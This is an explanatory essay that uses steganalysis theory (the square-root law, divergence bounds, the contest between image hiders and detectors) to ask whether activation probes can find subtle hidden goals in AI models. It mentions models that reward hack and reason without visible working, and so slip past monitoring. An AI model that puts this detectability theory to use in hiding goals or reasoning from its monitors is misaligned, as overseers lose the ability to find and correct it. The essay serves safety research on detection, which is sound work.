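# Do subtle hidden goals in AI models become undetectable? What the limits of steganalysis suggest

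## What is steganalysis, and why compare it with the search for hidden goals?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a letter, a photograph or a sound recording, so that an onlooker does not suspect that a message exists. Steganalysis is the task of deciding whether an object carries a hidden message. The analyst does not need to read the message or know what it is about. Steganography is old, and *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) cites Herodotus's account of a warning sent to the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. The statistical study of detection is much younger and developed mostly around digital images.

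AI safety researchers face a similar problem. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and software agents, may pursue a goal that it does not disclose, because someone wrote the goal into its instructions or because training put it there. An inspector with access to the model's internal numbers wants to know whether such a goal is present. Steganalysis has theorems and decades of measurements on how detection becomes less reliable as a hidden message gets smaller and more like the data around it. These results raise the question of whether subtle goals will become undetectable in the same way.

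### The prisoners and the warden

Anderson and Petitcolas trace the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. A warden, Willie, checks every letter between them and delivers those that look harmless. If he finds any sign of secret communication, he puts them both in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

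Most of the field's vocabulary fits this story. The cover is the innocent object or stream in which the sender may hide something. The payload is what the sender hides, measured in bits or in the number of altered elements. The key is a secret that Alice and Bob share beforehand and that tells Bob where to look. The warden is the person or program that inspects covers for payloads. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), a set of lecture slides, uses a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels as the cover. The photograph takes up 768 kilobytes, so a payload of 32 kilobytes gives an embedding rate (payload divided by cover size) of about 4 per cent.

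A simple way to hide data in such a picture is to overwrite the last binary digit of its colour values. The eye cannot see the difference, but Anderson and Petitcolas call it trivial for an alert third party to detect, because the warden can compute statistics that nobody could judge by looking. They also assume, as is usual in cryptography, that the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only the key.

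Encryption, by contrast, keeps an interceptor from understanding a message but leaves the scrambled text in plain sight. That would not help Alice and Bob, because a page of cipher is itself grounds for solitary confinement. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of encrypted traffic between a soldier and a hostile government, which is damning whatever it contains. Steganography hides the existence of the message, so it fails much earlier than encryption does. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, count a scheme as broken once an observer detects its use. In practice, people combine the two by encrypting the message and then hiding it.

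Simmons used the prison story as cover for his work on verifying nuclear arms treaties, which was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's facilities that would report facts such as the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to worry that the other's equipment might secretly send out more. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the smallest version of such a hidden channel. The inspecting country has a key that decrypts every transmission, and it checks that each one contains exactly the agreed message. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to that message, the sender can choose between them and so convey one bit to a partner who can tell them apart, while the inspector finds nothing wrong. Simmons showed that under reasonable conditions, noticing this channel could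 be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. An inspector with complete access to an object may therefore still be unable to tell what information it carries.

An active warden alters traffic in the hope of destroying hidden payloads. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a wartime-style postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" A passive warden only observes traffic and decides whether it carries a payload. The theory of detection addresses the passive warden's problem.

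### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Innocent letters follow a probability distribution P, and letters with a hidden payload follow a distribution Q. Willie opens one letter and has to guess which distribution it came from. Accusing an innocent letter is a false alarm, and passing one with a payload is a missed detection. He can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

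Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the detector reports a payload. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of payloads caught against the share of clean covers wrongly flagged, across all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random cover with a payload above a random cover without one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.0.

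How well can the best conceivable detector do? Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the answer for the detection of machine-written text, and the argument is the same for letters. Let the two kinds of letter be equally common, and let Willie know both distributions exactly. His best rule is to choose whichever distribution gives the letter in his hand the higher probability. He goes wrong when the less likely source was the true one, so each possible letter x adds half of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) to his average error. Summed over all letters, that makes half the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap in turn equals 1 − TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(x) and Q(x). Hence:

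lowest possible average error = ½ (1 − TV)

When the two distributions are identical, TV is 0 and Willie can do no better than guess at random. TV reaches 1 and the minimum error falls to zero only when the distributions have no letter in common. A better detector can't lower this minimum, because it is set by the overlap between the two sources of letters.

Total variation is awkward to calculate for long series of observations, as Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, point out in their analysis of covert radio signals. Theorists therefore usually work with the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for these two distributions is

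D = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average, over innocent covers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable a cover is under P than under Q. D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The cryptographer Christian Cachin based the standard definition of steganographic security on D. A hiding system is secure to level ε if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero. Barni and colleagues note that real schemes for digital media never reach zero, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to imitate it exactly.

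The definition is useful because D limits every detector at once. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, guarantees that TV is never larger than √(D/2). Put that into the expression for the lowest error and the result is

average error ≥ ½ (1 − √(D/2))

If D = 0.02, half of D is 0.01, and the square root of that is 0.1. The average error is then at least 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

To see how small this difference is, compare a fair coin, P, with a coin, Q, that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The divergence between them for one toss is almost exactly 0.02. A warden who sees a single toss can do no better than call heads suspicious. He then accuses the fair coin half the time and misses the loaded coin 40 per cent of the time, so his average error is 0.45 and his AUROC is 0.55. Other pairs of distributions with the same total variation can give a somewhat higher AUROC, but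 none can exceed 0.595, according to a formula in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

The position looks worse for a warden who must keep false alarms down. With TV at 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so a warden who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate catches at most 15 per cent of payloads. If only 100 covers in 10,000 carry a payload, he catches at most 15 of them and flags 495 innocent ones. Schnell shows that even a good detector has this problem. If it is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine-written text, and one text in a hundred is machine-written, only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't account for how rare positive cases are, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be hard to use.

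A small D guarantees that detection is poor, but even when D is large, it is possible that nobody has a detector good enough to exploit it. Above D = 2, the bound rules nothing out. It also assumes that the warden has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of both distributions, and real wardens have neither. D is the divergence for everything the warden observes, so evidence accumulates if he can collect many tosses or letters. To stay hidden, the sender must then limit the total payload to an amount proportional to the square root of the amount of cover (the square-root law).

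### Activations, probes and hidden objectives

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a long series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with every word the model processes, while its weights, the settings fixed by training, stay the same from one input to the next. The activations contain whatever the model has computed so far about the text and what to write next.

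Nobody can read such lists directly, so researchers train probes on them. A probe is a small classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. To build one, a researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, fits the coefficients, and then measures the AUROC on examples left out of the fitting. In steganalysis terms, the probe is a detector and the activations are the cover. The error bound applies to the probe in full, because a probe can only summarise the activations, and no summary can separate two distributions better than the complete data can.

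A hidden objective can enter a model through its prompt or through fine-tuning. The prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers. A company that deploys a chatbot might add an instruction to favour one brand of printer and keep this secret. The model's weights are then the same as in copies without the instruction, and any trace in the activations comes from the model reading the instruction. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. A fine-tuned model can favour the printer without being instructed to, because the preference is in its weights. Either way, the objective may affect behaviour only in certain circumstances, called its activation condition (unrelated to the activations mentioned above). For example, the model might favour the printer only when a customer mentions an office.

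Testing a detector requires cases where the right answer is known, but nobody has a set of models confirmed to have developed secret goals by accident. Researchers therefore deliberately give models a known hidden behaviour so that others can try to find it. They call these models "model organisms", a term from biology. A deliberately installed goal may leave a different trace from one that emerged during ordinary training, and it is hard to say in advance which would be easier to find.

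Activations have become more important as other ways of monitoring models have weakened, because reasoning that never appears as text still has to pass through them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let overseers follow what AI systems do are declining. One finding, which the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) relays in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

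There is some reason to think probes can find things there. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task, and its researchers built probes that detect it. This is encouraging, but it concerns something a model is doing at the moment of inspection. The signal from a goal that lies idle until its condition arrives, or that tilts an answer very slightly, might be much fainter.

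We can state the worry in terms of the prisoners' problem. Let P be the distribution of activations in an ordinary model and Q the distribution in the same model with a hidden objective. If D between them is 0.02 for a single answer, no probe on that answer can have an average error below 0.45. This bound holds for activations as it does for photographs, but it doesn't establish how the subtlety of a goal relates to the size of D. In a photograph the relation is fairly direct, since a shorter payload alters fewer pixels. For a goal, it is unclear what the equivalent of a pixel would be. A goal can be made subtler with milder wording, a rarer trigger or a smaller effect on each answer, and these changes need not disturb the activations in the same way or to the same degree.

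A real inspector also lacks the unlimited resources that the bound allows, and has only a finite number of answers, finite computing power, and an imperfect idea of what the ordinary model looks like. Under these limits, does a subtler goal leave a trace too weak for any feasible test to find?

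## Why does the safe payload grow only with the square root of the cover?

Under the square-root law, a sender who cannot imitate the cover exactly can safely hide a message whose length grows only with the square root of the cover's size. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia*. If a sender can hide y bits in one picture at a given risk, a picture with four times as many elements can hold only 2y bits at the same risk, so the embedding rate (hidden bits per element) must halve.

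Engineers expect an ordinary communication channel twice as long to carry twice as much. Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that steganography was different. He reasoned that more cover gives the warden better estimates of its statistics, so the sender can safely alter a smaller share of it, and "the rate might even tend to zero" (quoted in Filler, *Imperfect Stegosystems*, 2011). Ker suggested after experiments in 2004 that capacity grows more slowly than the cover, conjectured the square root in 2005 and first proved a version of the law in 2006. These early results concerned payloads divided among many covers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) adapted them to a single cover.

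### The theorem for independent pixels

Ker's lecture slides contain a simplified theorem. The cover consists of n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. In a clean cover, each pixel is 1 with probability p. The sender uses each pixel for the payload with probability m/n, so the payload occupies m pixels on average. A pixel that carries payload is 1 with a different probability, q. The warden knows n, m, p and q but not which pixels the sender used.

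The outcome depends on how m compares with √n as covers get larger:

- If m/√n grows without limit, there is a detector whose false alarms and missed detections both become as rare as the warden likes.
- If m/√n shrinks towards zero, every detector ends up close to guessing.

When m stays at a fixed multiple of √n, the best detector's error rate settles somewhere in between.

To prove the claim about large payloads, we need only one detector that works, and counting the ones is enough. Suppose q is larger than p. A clean cover contains np ones on average, and a cover with a payload contains np + m(q − p). The warden sets his threshold halfway between these averages and flags any cover with a higher count. He makes a mistake only if chance moves the count by at least half the gap, m(q − p)/2, in the wrong direction.

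Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens. For n independent pixels, the probability that the count strays from its average by t or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2t²/n). Substituting half the gap for t gives

each error rate ≤ exp[−m²(q − p)² / (2n)]

The exponent contains m²/n, which is the square of m/√n. If m/√n grows without limit, both error rates fall to zero. For instance, if q − p is 0.1 and the sender uses 50√n pixels, each error rate is below four in a million. In a cover of a million pixels, that payload would occupy 5 per cent of the pixels.

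The square root comes from chance variation. Every payload pixel shifts the count in the same direction, so the total shift is proportional to m. Random differences between pixels mostly cancel, so the natural variation in the count grows only as √n. If the payload is a fixed share of the cover, the shift must eventually exceed this variation as the cover grows.

Small payloads need a different kind of argument, because the failure of one detector doesn't exclude a cleverer one. Ker therefore turns to the KL divergence. With a payload present, the chance that a given pixel is 1 moves from p to p + (m/n)(q − p). Filler expands the resulting divergence as a series in the embedding rate m/n. The term proportional to the rate cancels, and the largest term that remains is

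D for one pixel ≈ (m/n)² (q − p)² / [2p(1 − p)]

The cancellation happens because divergence is zero when the embedding rate is zero and can never be negative, so its curve is flat at that point, like the bottom of a bowl. Halving a small embedding rate therefore cuts the evidence in each pixel to a quarter.

Because the pixels are independent, their divergences add up, and n of them give

total D ≈ m²(q − p)² / [2p(1 − p)n]

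A larger cover gives the warden more pixels to examine, but spreading the same payload m over n pixels reduces the evidence in each pixel in proportion to 1/n². The total evidence therefore falls as 1/n, so a larger cover helps the sender on balance. If m/√n tends to zero, so does the total divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality the warden's lowest possible average error then tends to one half.

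### A worked example

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, clean pixels are 1 half the time and payload pixels are 1 slightly more often. A clean image of 10,000 pixels has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A payload of 100 pixels adds 10 ones on average. That is a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which the warden can hardly distinguish from chance.

| Pixels in cover | Payload pixels | Embedding rate | Extra ones | Standard deviation | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
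|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 50 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

When the cover grows a hundredfold and the payload only tenfold, the payload is no easier or harder for the warden to detect. If the sender instead keeps the rate at 1 per cent, the shift in the larger cover is 2 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 0.92. At a hundred million pixels, the shift is 20 standard deviations and the warden makes almost no mistakes.

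No other test would do better than counting. The pixels are independent and all follow the same rule, so their order adds no evidence. In the rows where the payload is √n pixels, the total divergence is 0.02, the same as for a single toss of the loaded coin, even though the warden has examined up to a million pixels.

### Fisher information sets the constant

Two senders can both obey the law and hide very different amounts, because the law fixes only how the safe payload grows. The amount also depends on Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply a distribution changes as some parameter moves. Here the parameter is the embedding rate, starting from zero. If I is the Fisher information per pixel, then for small rates

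total D ≈ ½ n (m/n)² I

For binary pixels, I equals (q − p)² / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.04 in the example. Filler shows that for small payloads in large covers, the best detector's scores for clean and altered covers form two bell curves whose centres are m√(I/n) standard deviations apart. A sender who can tolerate a separation of d may therefore use

m = d √(n/I)

pixels. With I = 0.04, this comes to 5√n pixels for each standard deviation of separation. If q were 0.51 instead of 0.6, I would be a hundred times smaller and the sender could use 50√n. Imitating the cover ten times more closely makes the safe payload ten times larger in a cover of any given size. It doesn't alter the growth, and a cover four times as large still allows only twice the payload.

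The square root law stops applying only when the Fisher information, I, is exactly zero. Filler proves that if the sender alters pixels independently of one another, zero Fisher information is equivalent to perfect security. The safe payload can then grow in proportion to the cover, but Barni and colleagues point out that only a sender who knows the cover distribution can achieve this.

Filler calls the constant the root rate and proposes measuring capacity by it, in bits per square root of cover size. He also separates the cover's contribution from that of the hiding method. Some kinds of image are more sensitive to alteration than others, and some methods disturb the sensitive features more. Ker has estimated Fisher information directly from photographs, although he describes the computational challenges as considerable. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026), a theoretical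 study of hidden marks in AI-generated material, calls Fisher information "the engine of the square-root law" and states the law in terms of a fixed limit on total divergence.

So far m has been the number of altered pixels, but the number of bits they convey can grow slightly faster. A sender can communicate through the choice of which pixels to alter as well as through their new values. Choosing 100 pixels out of 10,000 can convey about 800 bits, even before counting the new values. Choosing 1,000 out of a million can convey about 11,400, so ten times as many alterations carry about fourteen times as many bits. Filler concludes that with the best coding, the safe message grows as √n log n, which is still far slower than the cover. This coding doesn't change the argument about detection, because the warden's evidence depends on the alterations.

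### Covers with memory

Real pixels aren't independent. A pixel in a patch of sky usually resembles the one beside it, and a sender who preserves the number of ones may still disturb that resemblance. For example, half the pixels in a black-and-white picture might be 1, and neighbouring pixels might agree 90 per cent of the time. If the sender overwrites 1 per cent of the pixels with fair coin tosses, half the pixels are still 1 on average, so counting ones is useless. But an overwritten pixel agrees with its neighbour only half the time, so the share of neighbouring pairs that agree drops to about 89.2 per cent, and a warden can look for that drop by counting pairs.

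Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to covers with this sort of memory. They model the cover as a stationary Markov chain, in which each pixel's probabilities depend on the value of the pixel before it, by the same rule throughout. The proof assumes that the sender alters pixels independently of one another and that the hiding method is imperfect.

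In Filler's dissertation, the warden detects large payloads by counting how often a particular pair of values occurs side by side. Filler proves that if a hiding method of this type is detectable at all in such a cover, at least one pair changes in frequency, and for small payloads the change is proportional to the embedding rate. Neighbouring pairs are not independent, which could in principle make the count vary too much to be useful. However, the influence of one pixel on later ones fades exponentially with distance, so distant parts of the image are almost independent and the variation in the count stays on the order of √n. For small payloads, the same fading keeps the divergence per pixel below a constant times the square of the embedding rate, so the total divergence is again of order m²/n.

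The theorem assumes that the warden knows the cover distribution completely, which nobody does for photographs. Filler notes that the limit on the sender doesn't depend on this assumption. To catch a payload that grows too fast, the warden needs a statistic that the payload shifts and the normal value of that statistic.

### How long must the secret key be?

The recipient uses the shared key to find which pixels to read, and Ker points out that the simple theorem implies an enormous key. If the sender may use any ordered sequence of 100 positions in a cover of 10,000 pixels, specifying the sequence takes about 1,330 bits. The key would be much longer than the payload, which is 100 bits at one bit per chosen pixel.

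Suppose instead that the key has k bits, which limits the sender to 2^k possible sequences. A warden with unlimited computing power could test each of them. In the example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, let the payload occupy 10,000 of the cover's 100 million pixels. The payload adds 1,000 ones, which is an excess of only 0.2 standard deviations over the whole cover but 20 standard deviations over the 10,000 pixels in the correct sequence.

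The warden will also see large excesses on some wrong sequences by chance, and the largest of these grows with the number of sequences he tests. For 2^k sequences, it is roughly √(2k ln 2) standard deviations. With a 128-bit key, that is about 13 standard deviations, so the correct sequence would stand out clearly. The sender needs a key of at least about 290 bits to hide the correct sequence among the wrong ones, and doubling the payload doubles the key length required.

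Ker proved a general result of this kind in 2009 and summarised it as a requirement that the key be at least linear in the payload. The requirement is not universal, as Ker's 2010 paper *The Square Root Law does not require a linear key* indicates. Whether it holds evidently depends on how one models the hiding. It also depends on what the warden can compute, since no computer could test 2^128 sequences one by one.

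Covert radio also obeys a square-root law, and there too the need for a shared secret depends on the conditions. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) uses a secret codebook in its proofs but cites later work that removes the need for one when the intended receiver has a better channel than the warden.

Their main result concerns a warden who doesn't know which of T time slots a transmission might use, so he has to monitor them all. Among many slots, the noisiest is well above average even when nothing is sent, so he has to raise his threshold to avoid false alarms. This lets the sender transmit on the order of √(n log T) bits in a slot of n symbols, compared with √n when the warden knows the slot. The gain is modest, since √(log T) is less than 4 for a million slots, using the natural logarithm. The warden therefore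 loses little sensitivity by not knowing the slot, although he has to examine a million times as much data.

### How artificial are the assumptions?

Ker himself calls the model of independent pixels unrealistic. He also points out a smaller flaw in the simple theorem, which is that a fixed-size payload makes the choices of pixels slightly dependent, because using one position leaves fewer payload pixels for the rest. In 2010 he conjectured that the law would hold for all Markov random fields in which influence fades exponentially. In a Markov random field, a pixel can depend on neighbours on every side, as in a photograph, not only on the one before it.

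In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) considers the law a robust rule of thumb for imperfect hiding. As a theorem, it had applied only to artificial covers such as independent pixels and simple Markov chains, and the paper extends it to Markov random fields. This is a considerable improvement, but camera images are still more complicated than any of these models.

Other researchers have objected to treating the law as universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it with "a pinch of salt", because the proofs cover only some hiding methods and different models allow the payload to grow in proportion to the cover. The disagreement is largely about which hiding methods are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) mentions one exception, in which a sender exceeds the square root by selecting which part of the cover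 to overwrite. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the sender chooses pixels independently of their contents.

These objections concern the limit on the sender more than the principle behind it. A larger cover helps the warden only if the payload keeps shifting a measurable statistic in the same direction. If a sender can avoid that, by imitating the cover exactly or choosing positions cleverly, evidence stops accumulating and the square root limit no longer applies.

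### Tests on real images

Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested the law in 2008 on three steganography methods in actual use. One of them, nsF5, hides data in JPEG files. A JPEG file stores each small block of an image as coefficients that describe how brightness varies across the block. The method slightly alters the non-zero coefficients, so the number of them serves as the cover size n.

For each cover size n, the researchers searched for the largest payload that left their detector with a fixed average error. Filler reprints the results for nsF5. The payload grew as n to the power 0.532 at an average error of 10 per cent, and as n to the power 0.535 at 25 per cent. The exponent would be 0.5 for exact square-root growth and 1 for growth in proportion to the cover. With the measured exponents, a cover sixteen times as large allows about 4.4 times the payload, while the square root law predicts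 4 times.

Hiding and detection methods both improved a good deal over the next decade, so Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the experiments with newer tools. The hiding method, J-UNIWARD, is adaptive, which means it estimates how detectable each possible alteration would be and favours the least detectable ones. The detector used a much larger set of image statistics than those available in 2008. The law still held on two large collections of images, although √n log n appeared to describe the safe payload more precisely than √n. One would expect √n log n growth from modern methods, because they convey information through the choice of which positions to alter.

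A later experiment with neural networks gave a different result. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images*, tried to build sets of images that differed in size but were equally hard to classify. They cropped large photographs in a way that preserved the mix of easy and difficult areas for hiding, then set the payloads using the law, including its logarithmic factor. They embedded 0.4 bits per pixel in images 256 pixels wide, which implied 0.225 bits per pixel at a width of 512. Separately trained copies of one network reached 69 per cent accuracy on the smaller images and 62 per cent on the larger ones, so the law had reduced the embedding rate by more than was needed to keep detection equally hard.

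The researchers then adjusted the payloads by trial and error until a second network was about 76 to 77 per cent accurate at every size:

| Image width in pixels | Bits per pixel under the law | Bits per pixel at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 512 | 0.225 | 0.3204 |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.28895 |

The largest images have sixteen times as many pixels as the smallest. The square-root law, with its logarithmic factor, allows the total payload to grow fivefold, but the payload at equal detection accuracy grew by a factor of 11.6. This gives an exponent of about 0.88, much closer to proportional growth than to a square root.

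Planolles and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the law's assumptions, which real images don't meet because they have a finite size and their pixels are not independent. The networks may also have made poor use of the additional pixels. The theorem guarantees that a near-perfect detector exists when the payload grows too fast, but not that training will produce one. El-Arsh and colleagues found a similar gap when they calculated how much a sender could hide from an optimal detector. Their limit was small compared with the embedding rates of existing methods, partly because researchers had assessed those methods against weaker detectors.

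## What did decades of competition between hiders and detectors show?

The square-root law describes a warden with the best possible detector, which no real warden has had. Researchers who hid data in images and researchers who tried to detect it each worked against the other side's latest published work. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two fields as driving each other forward in this way. An error rate from this literature therefore applies to one hiding method, one detector and one payload, and a better detector can change it a great deal.

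### Least-significant-bit replacement

The first popular method for hiding data in digital images was least-significant-bit replacement, which overwrites the last binary digit of pixel values. In a greyscale picture, each pixel has a value from 0 to 255. Overwriting the last digit can turn a 100 into a 101 or the reverse, but it can never turn a 100 into a 99. The values therefore form fixed pairs, and a pixel's value can only change to the other value in its pair.

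Suppose 6,000 pixels in a clean picture have the value 100 and 4,000 have the value 101. The bits of an encrypted message look like coin tosses, so a sender who overwrites the last bit of every pixel leaves about 5,000 of each. The same evening out happens in every other pair of values, such as 102 and 103. Unaltered photographs rarely show this pattern, and in 1999 Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published a statistical test for it.

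Their test works less well when a small payload is scattered across the picture. If the sender overwrites a random tenth of the pixels, the counts become about 5,900 and 4,100. A warden who has never seen the original picture has no reason to find those numbers odd.

Jessica Fridrich, Miroslav Goljan and Rui Du avoided this problem in 2001 by using the picture as its own comparison. Their test flips some of the pixels and measures how much rougher the picture becomes, once within the sender's pairs (100 with 101) and once within shifted pairs (101 with 102). In a clean photograph, both kinds of flipping add about the same roughness. After replacement they don't, because the sender has already flipped many pixels within the first set of pairs and none within the second. The difference grows with the payload, so the warden can both detect the payload and estimate its length.

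Both tests are targeted detectors, designed around a known flaw in one hiding method. They can be very sensitive, but they depend on that flaw. Hiders removed it with a small change called least-significant-bit matching. When a pixel's last binary digit is wrong for the message, the sender adds or subtracts one at random, so a 100 may become either 99 or 101. The fixed pairs disappear, and tests based on them stop working even though the message is just as long. Only a little extra noise remains, and it is much harder to measure.

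### Methods that preserved chosen statistics

Hiders also tried to preserve the statistics that detectors used. OutGuess, which Niels Provos published in 2001, hid data in the coefficients of JPEG files. It then altered some of the unused coefficients until the overall count of each value matched the original, so a warden who compared those counts found nothing wrong.

Fridrich, Goljan and Dorin Hogea detected OutGuess the following year with a different statistic. JPEG compression processes a picture in 8-by-8-pixel blocks, and altering the coefficients makes brightness jump slightly at the borders between blocks. OutGuess did not protect those borders, and its corrections altered the picture further.

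Westfeld's F5, also from 2001, altered coefficients while keeping the general shape of their distribution natural-looking. In his paper's subtitle, Westfeld promised high capacity "despite better steganalysis". Fridrich and her colleagues broke F5 in 2002. They decompressed the suspect picture, cropped it by a few pixels so that the old blocks no longer lined up, and compressed it again. This produced coefficients close to those of the clean picture, which the warden could compare with the suspect file's. The nsF5 method, used in the 2008 tests of the square-root law, is a later version of F5.

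These defeats are real cases of the problem in the earlier black-and-white picture, where the number of ones was normal but neighbouring pixels matched too rarely. A photograph has far more statistics than a sender can list, so a sender who preserves some of them can still be detected through the others.

Researchers therefore began to build detectors that measure many statistics at once and use a classifier trained on examples to weight them. These detectors are called universal, or blind, because they are not built around one method's flaw. Barni and colleagues describe the aim as finding features that respond to embedding but not to the content of the picture. The features may suit many methods, but the detectors are not fully universal, because the classifier must be trained on clean and altered images, and the altered ones come from methods the trainer knows about. A new method that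 changes the features in a different way may escape detection.

### Adaptive embedding and the attack on HUGO

Next, hiders focused on which pixels to alter rather than how to alter them. A changed pixel stands out in a blue sky or an overexposed window but is hard to notice in sand, grass or trees, where nobody can predict the pixels precisely. In adaptive embedding, the sender gives each pixel a score estimating how detectable a change to it would be, then chooses the alterations that convey the message with the lowest total score. Filler developed codes that do this almost as well as is theoretically possible, so designers could concentrate on improving the scores.

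HUGO, short for "highly undetectable stego", was an early and influential example. Filler designed it with Tomáš Pevný and Patrick Bas, and they calculated its costs from a large statistical model of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In 2010, they reported that it could hide messages seven times as long as least-significant-bit matching could at the same level of security. They measured security with the detectors of the time, some of which used the same kind of pixel differences that HUGO was designed to protect.

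HUGO's designers then invited others to break it. In the BOSS contest (Break Our Steganographic System), which ran from 2010 to early 2011, teams had to sort 1,000 pictures into clean ones and ones with a HUGO payload of 0.4 bits per pixel. The winning team sorted about 80 per cent correctly. Its paper, *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011), still called the method "one of the most advanced steganographic systems ever published". An error rate of about 20 per cent would be a poor basis for an accusation, but it shows that the payloads were far from undetectable.

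The team succeeded by measuring much more than HUGO's designers had protected, including more elaborate comparisons among neighbouring pixels. Adaptivity also carries a risk, because the sender's choice of pixels depends on the picture, and a warden who knows the method can calculate roughly which pixels the sender would prefer. *Steganalysis of content adaptive steganography in spatial domain*, which gives the technical details of the attack on HUGO, sets out to examine how useful adaptivity is when the warden can do this. It describes adaptive methods as having low detectability "at least when measured using" feature-based detectors trained on a given source of covers.

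The UNIWARD family, which Vojtěch Holub and Fridrich introduced in 2013, improved the choice of which pixels to alter. Pixels along a sharp edge can be predicted by following its direction, even though a simple formula rates the area as complex and therefore safe to change. UNIWARD penalizes changes wherever the surroundings are predictable in any of several directions, which steers the payload towards texture that is unpredictable in all of them. The version for uncompressed pixels, S-UNIWARD, became a standard test for new detectors, so several generations of them can be compared against the same method at the same payload.

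### From rich models to neural networks

The attack on HUGO grew into a general approach called the rich model. The detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the prediction, which removes most of the picture's content and leaves a noisy remainder where alterations are easier to see. It repeats this with many prediction rules, then counts how often each combination of neighbouring values occurs in the remainders.

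The best-known version produces 34,671 numbers, called features, for each picture. With that many inputs, a single classifier can easily learn patterns that occur only by chance in the training set. Researchers therefore train an ensemble of many simple classifiers, each on a random selection of the features, and combine their votes. *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography*, for example, used 1,000 features per classifier.

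The rich model has an error of about 20 per cent against S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. Barni and colleagues regard the model as a step towards automating steganalysis, because an analyst facing a new method can retrain a detector on the same features instead of inventing a test.

Convolutional neural networks automated detection further. They pass small filters over a picture and learn from examples which patterns to look for, so the analyst no longer has to choose the statistics. *WISERNet* (2018) reports that Tan and Li made the first attempt, and that in 2016 Xu and colleagues built a network that did better than hand-designed features.

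Standard object-recognition networks needed some changes before they worked for steganalysis. They average neighbouring values early on to bring out shapes, but this removes the payload, which resembles faint noise. Barni and colleagues point out that the analyst has to treat the picture's content as noise. Many steganalysis networks therefore begin with filters that suppress the content, much as the rich model does.

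Early networks still had some parts designed by hand, such as fixed filters. *Deep Residual Network for Steganalysis of Digital Images* criticises this practice and presents SRNet, a network that learns nearly everything from data. *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an independent reconstruction, reports an accuracy of 89.43 per cent against S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel and gives the original paper's figure as 89.77 per cent. The error had fallen from about 20 per cent to about 10 for the same hiding method and payload, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. Barni and colleagues show the same sequence for HILL, another adaptive method. At 0.4 bits per pixel, they attribute the improvements in detection from 2011 to 2016 to rich models and those of 2017 and 2018 to neural networks.

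An early network from Lionel Pibre, Marc Chaumont and colleagues appeared to do better than either, with a reported error of only 7.4 per cent against S-UNIWARD at the same payload. However, they used the same secret key for every picture, as they state in the paper's title. The key determines how the sender scatters the message, so reusing it gives the alterations a common pattern that a network can learn. A careful sender would not reuse the key, and the SRNet reconstruction comes with instructions to change the random seed for each picture.

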